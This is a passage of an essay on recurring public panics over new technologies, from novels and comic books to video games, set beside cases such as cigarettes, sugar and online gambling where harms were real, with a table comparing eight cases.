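The psychologist Amy Orben described a run of such scares in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 judged more than half of the children in her study to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Within fifteen years television had taken over from radio drama and become the new worry. On Orben's account, each new technology alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again from scratch. A newer technology then arrives before they have anything useful to report. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning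 that psychology may become an accomplice to "a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics".

The novel is the oldest well-documented modern example. In the late eighteenth century, German critics warned of a "reading mania" that would leave the young idle, overexcited and unfit for ordinary life. Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* for fear that readers would copy its hero's suicide. Novels went on to sell in far greater numbers without the harm the critics predicted. Other media then took most of the novel's place in people's leisure, and teachers now worry that children read too few novels.

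Comic books are a poor test of whether escalation stops by itself. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* that they turned children to crime, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. That autumn the publishers adopted a strict code, which drove most crime and horror titles off the stands, and sales slumped. Carol Tilley, a historian who read Wertham's papers, found in 2012 that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence, so comics probably never did the harm he claimed. But the code came in just as television was taking their readers, and nobody can say how comics would have developed without either.

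In 1982 the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, said that children were becoming addicted to video games, body and soul. His warning was right about only a few players. The World Health Organization now recognises gaming disorder, and surveys with strict criteria find it in perhaps 2% of players. Americans also spend more time on games each year. Arrests of young Americans for violent crime fell by more than half after the mid-1990s while games became far more realistic, which counts against the best-known later fear, that violent games would make teenagers violent.

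Fading fears are weak evidence of safety. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe it corrupts the young, and notes that hardly anyone now complains about books or the printing press. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes similar panics over portable cameras, drones and wearable devices, which subsided as societies adapted. But familiarity reassures people whether or not a product is harmless. Early in the twentieth century, 15 US states banned or restricted cigarettes, largely on moral grounds. By the 1950s most Americans had grown up around cigarettes, and the campaigners behind those laws seemed old-fashioned by the time doctors had evidence of harm.

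Orben's argument also supports the sceptic less than it first seems to. If researchers drop each technology when the next one arrives, they never establish that it was harmless.

### Eight cases side by side

| Case | Peak | How long people had known of harm | What did most of the work | Did use fall or move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1963, at 4,345 per adult a year | About 10 years | Published evidence, with tax and bans later | Fell by over 70% by 2012; since 2017 smokers' numbers have fallen as vapers' have risen |
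| Added sugar | 1999, at 153.6 lb a person | 22 years after official advice | Unclear: tastes, corn prices and fuel law | Fell by a fifth, then stalled; other calories probably replaced it |
| Body weight | Perhaps 2017–2022, at about 40% obese | Many decades | Appetite drugs, if the fall is real | Too early to tell |
| Television | 2009–10, at 8 h 55 min per household | No agreed harm | Limited time | Moved to other screens |
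| Online gambling | None yet | Before legalization | Nothing so far | Still rising |
| Novels | Not recorded | Harm feared, not found | None needed | Moved to newer media |
| Comic books | Early 1950s | Harm feared, not found | Publishers' code and television | Moved to television |
| Video games | None yet | Harm to a small minority | Nothing so far | Still rising |

The eight rows are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often products overshoot. On a generous reading, four of them went into overshoot for many people: cigarettes, sugar, body weight and gambling. Even if the eight were a random draw from all the products people have worried about, a standard 95% interval for the share that overshoot would run from 16% to 84%. They are not random, because people remember a product when it did great damage or when the fuss about it now seems silly. Sugar and body weight are also partly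 the same case. The rows leave out products that bored everyone within a year and left no statistics, as most toys and fads do. Including them would improve the sceptic's record a good deal, although few of them had competitors making them stronger for decades.

The cases are more useful for ruling out universal claims, since one clear counterexample is enough. Cigarettes disprove the claim that overshoot always stops before it does serious harm, and novels disprove the opposite claim, that anything which triggers our responses more strongly each year must end in overshoot.

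Online casinos are only pictures and sounds on a screen, with money attached, yet they have ruined people who understood the risks. This shows that media are not necessarily safe just because they put nothing into the body.

The danger of smoking was unusually easy to understand, because one product caused one deadly disease that had once been rare. Even so, cigarette consumption did not halve until 1999, nearly half a century after the evidence was established.
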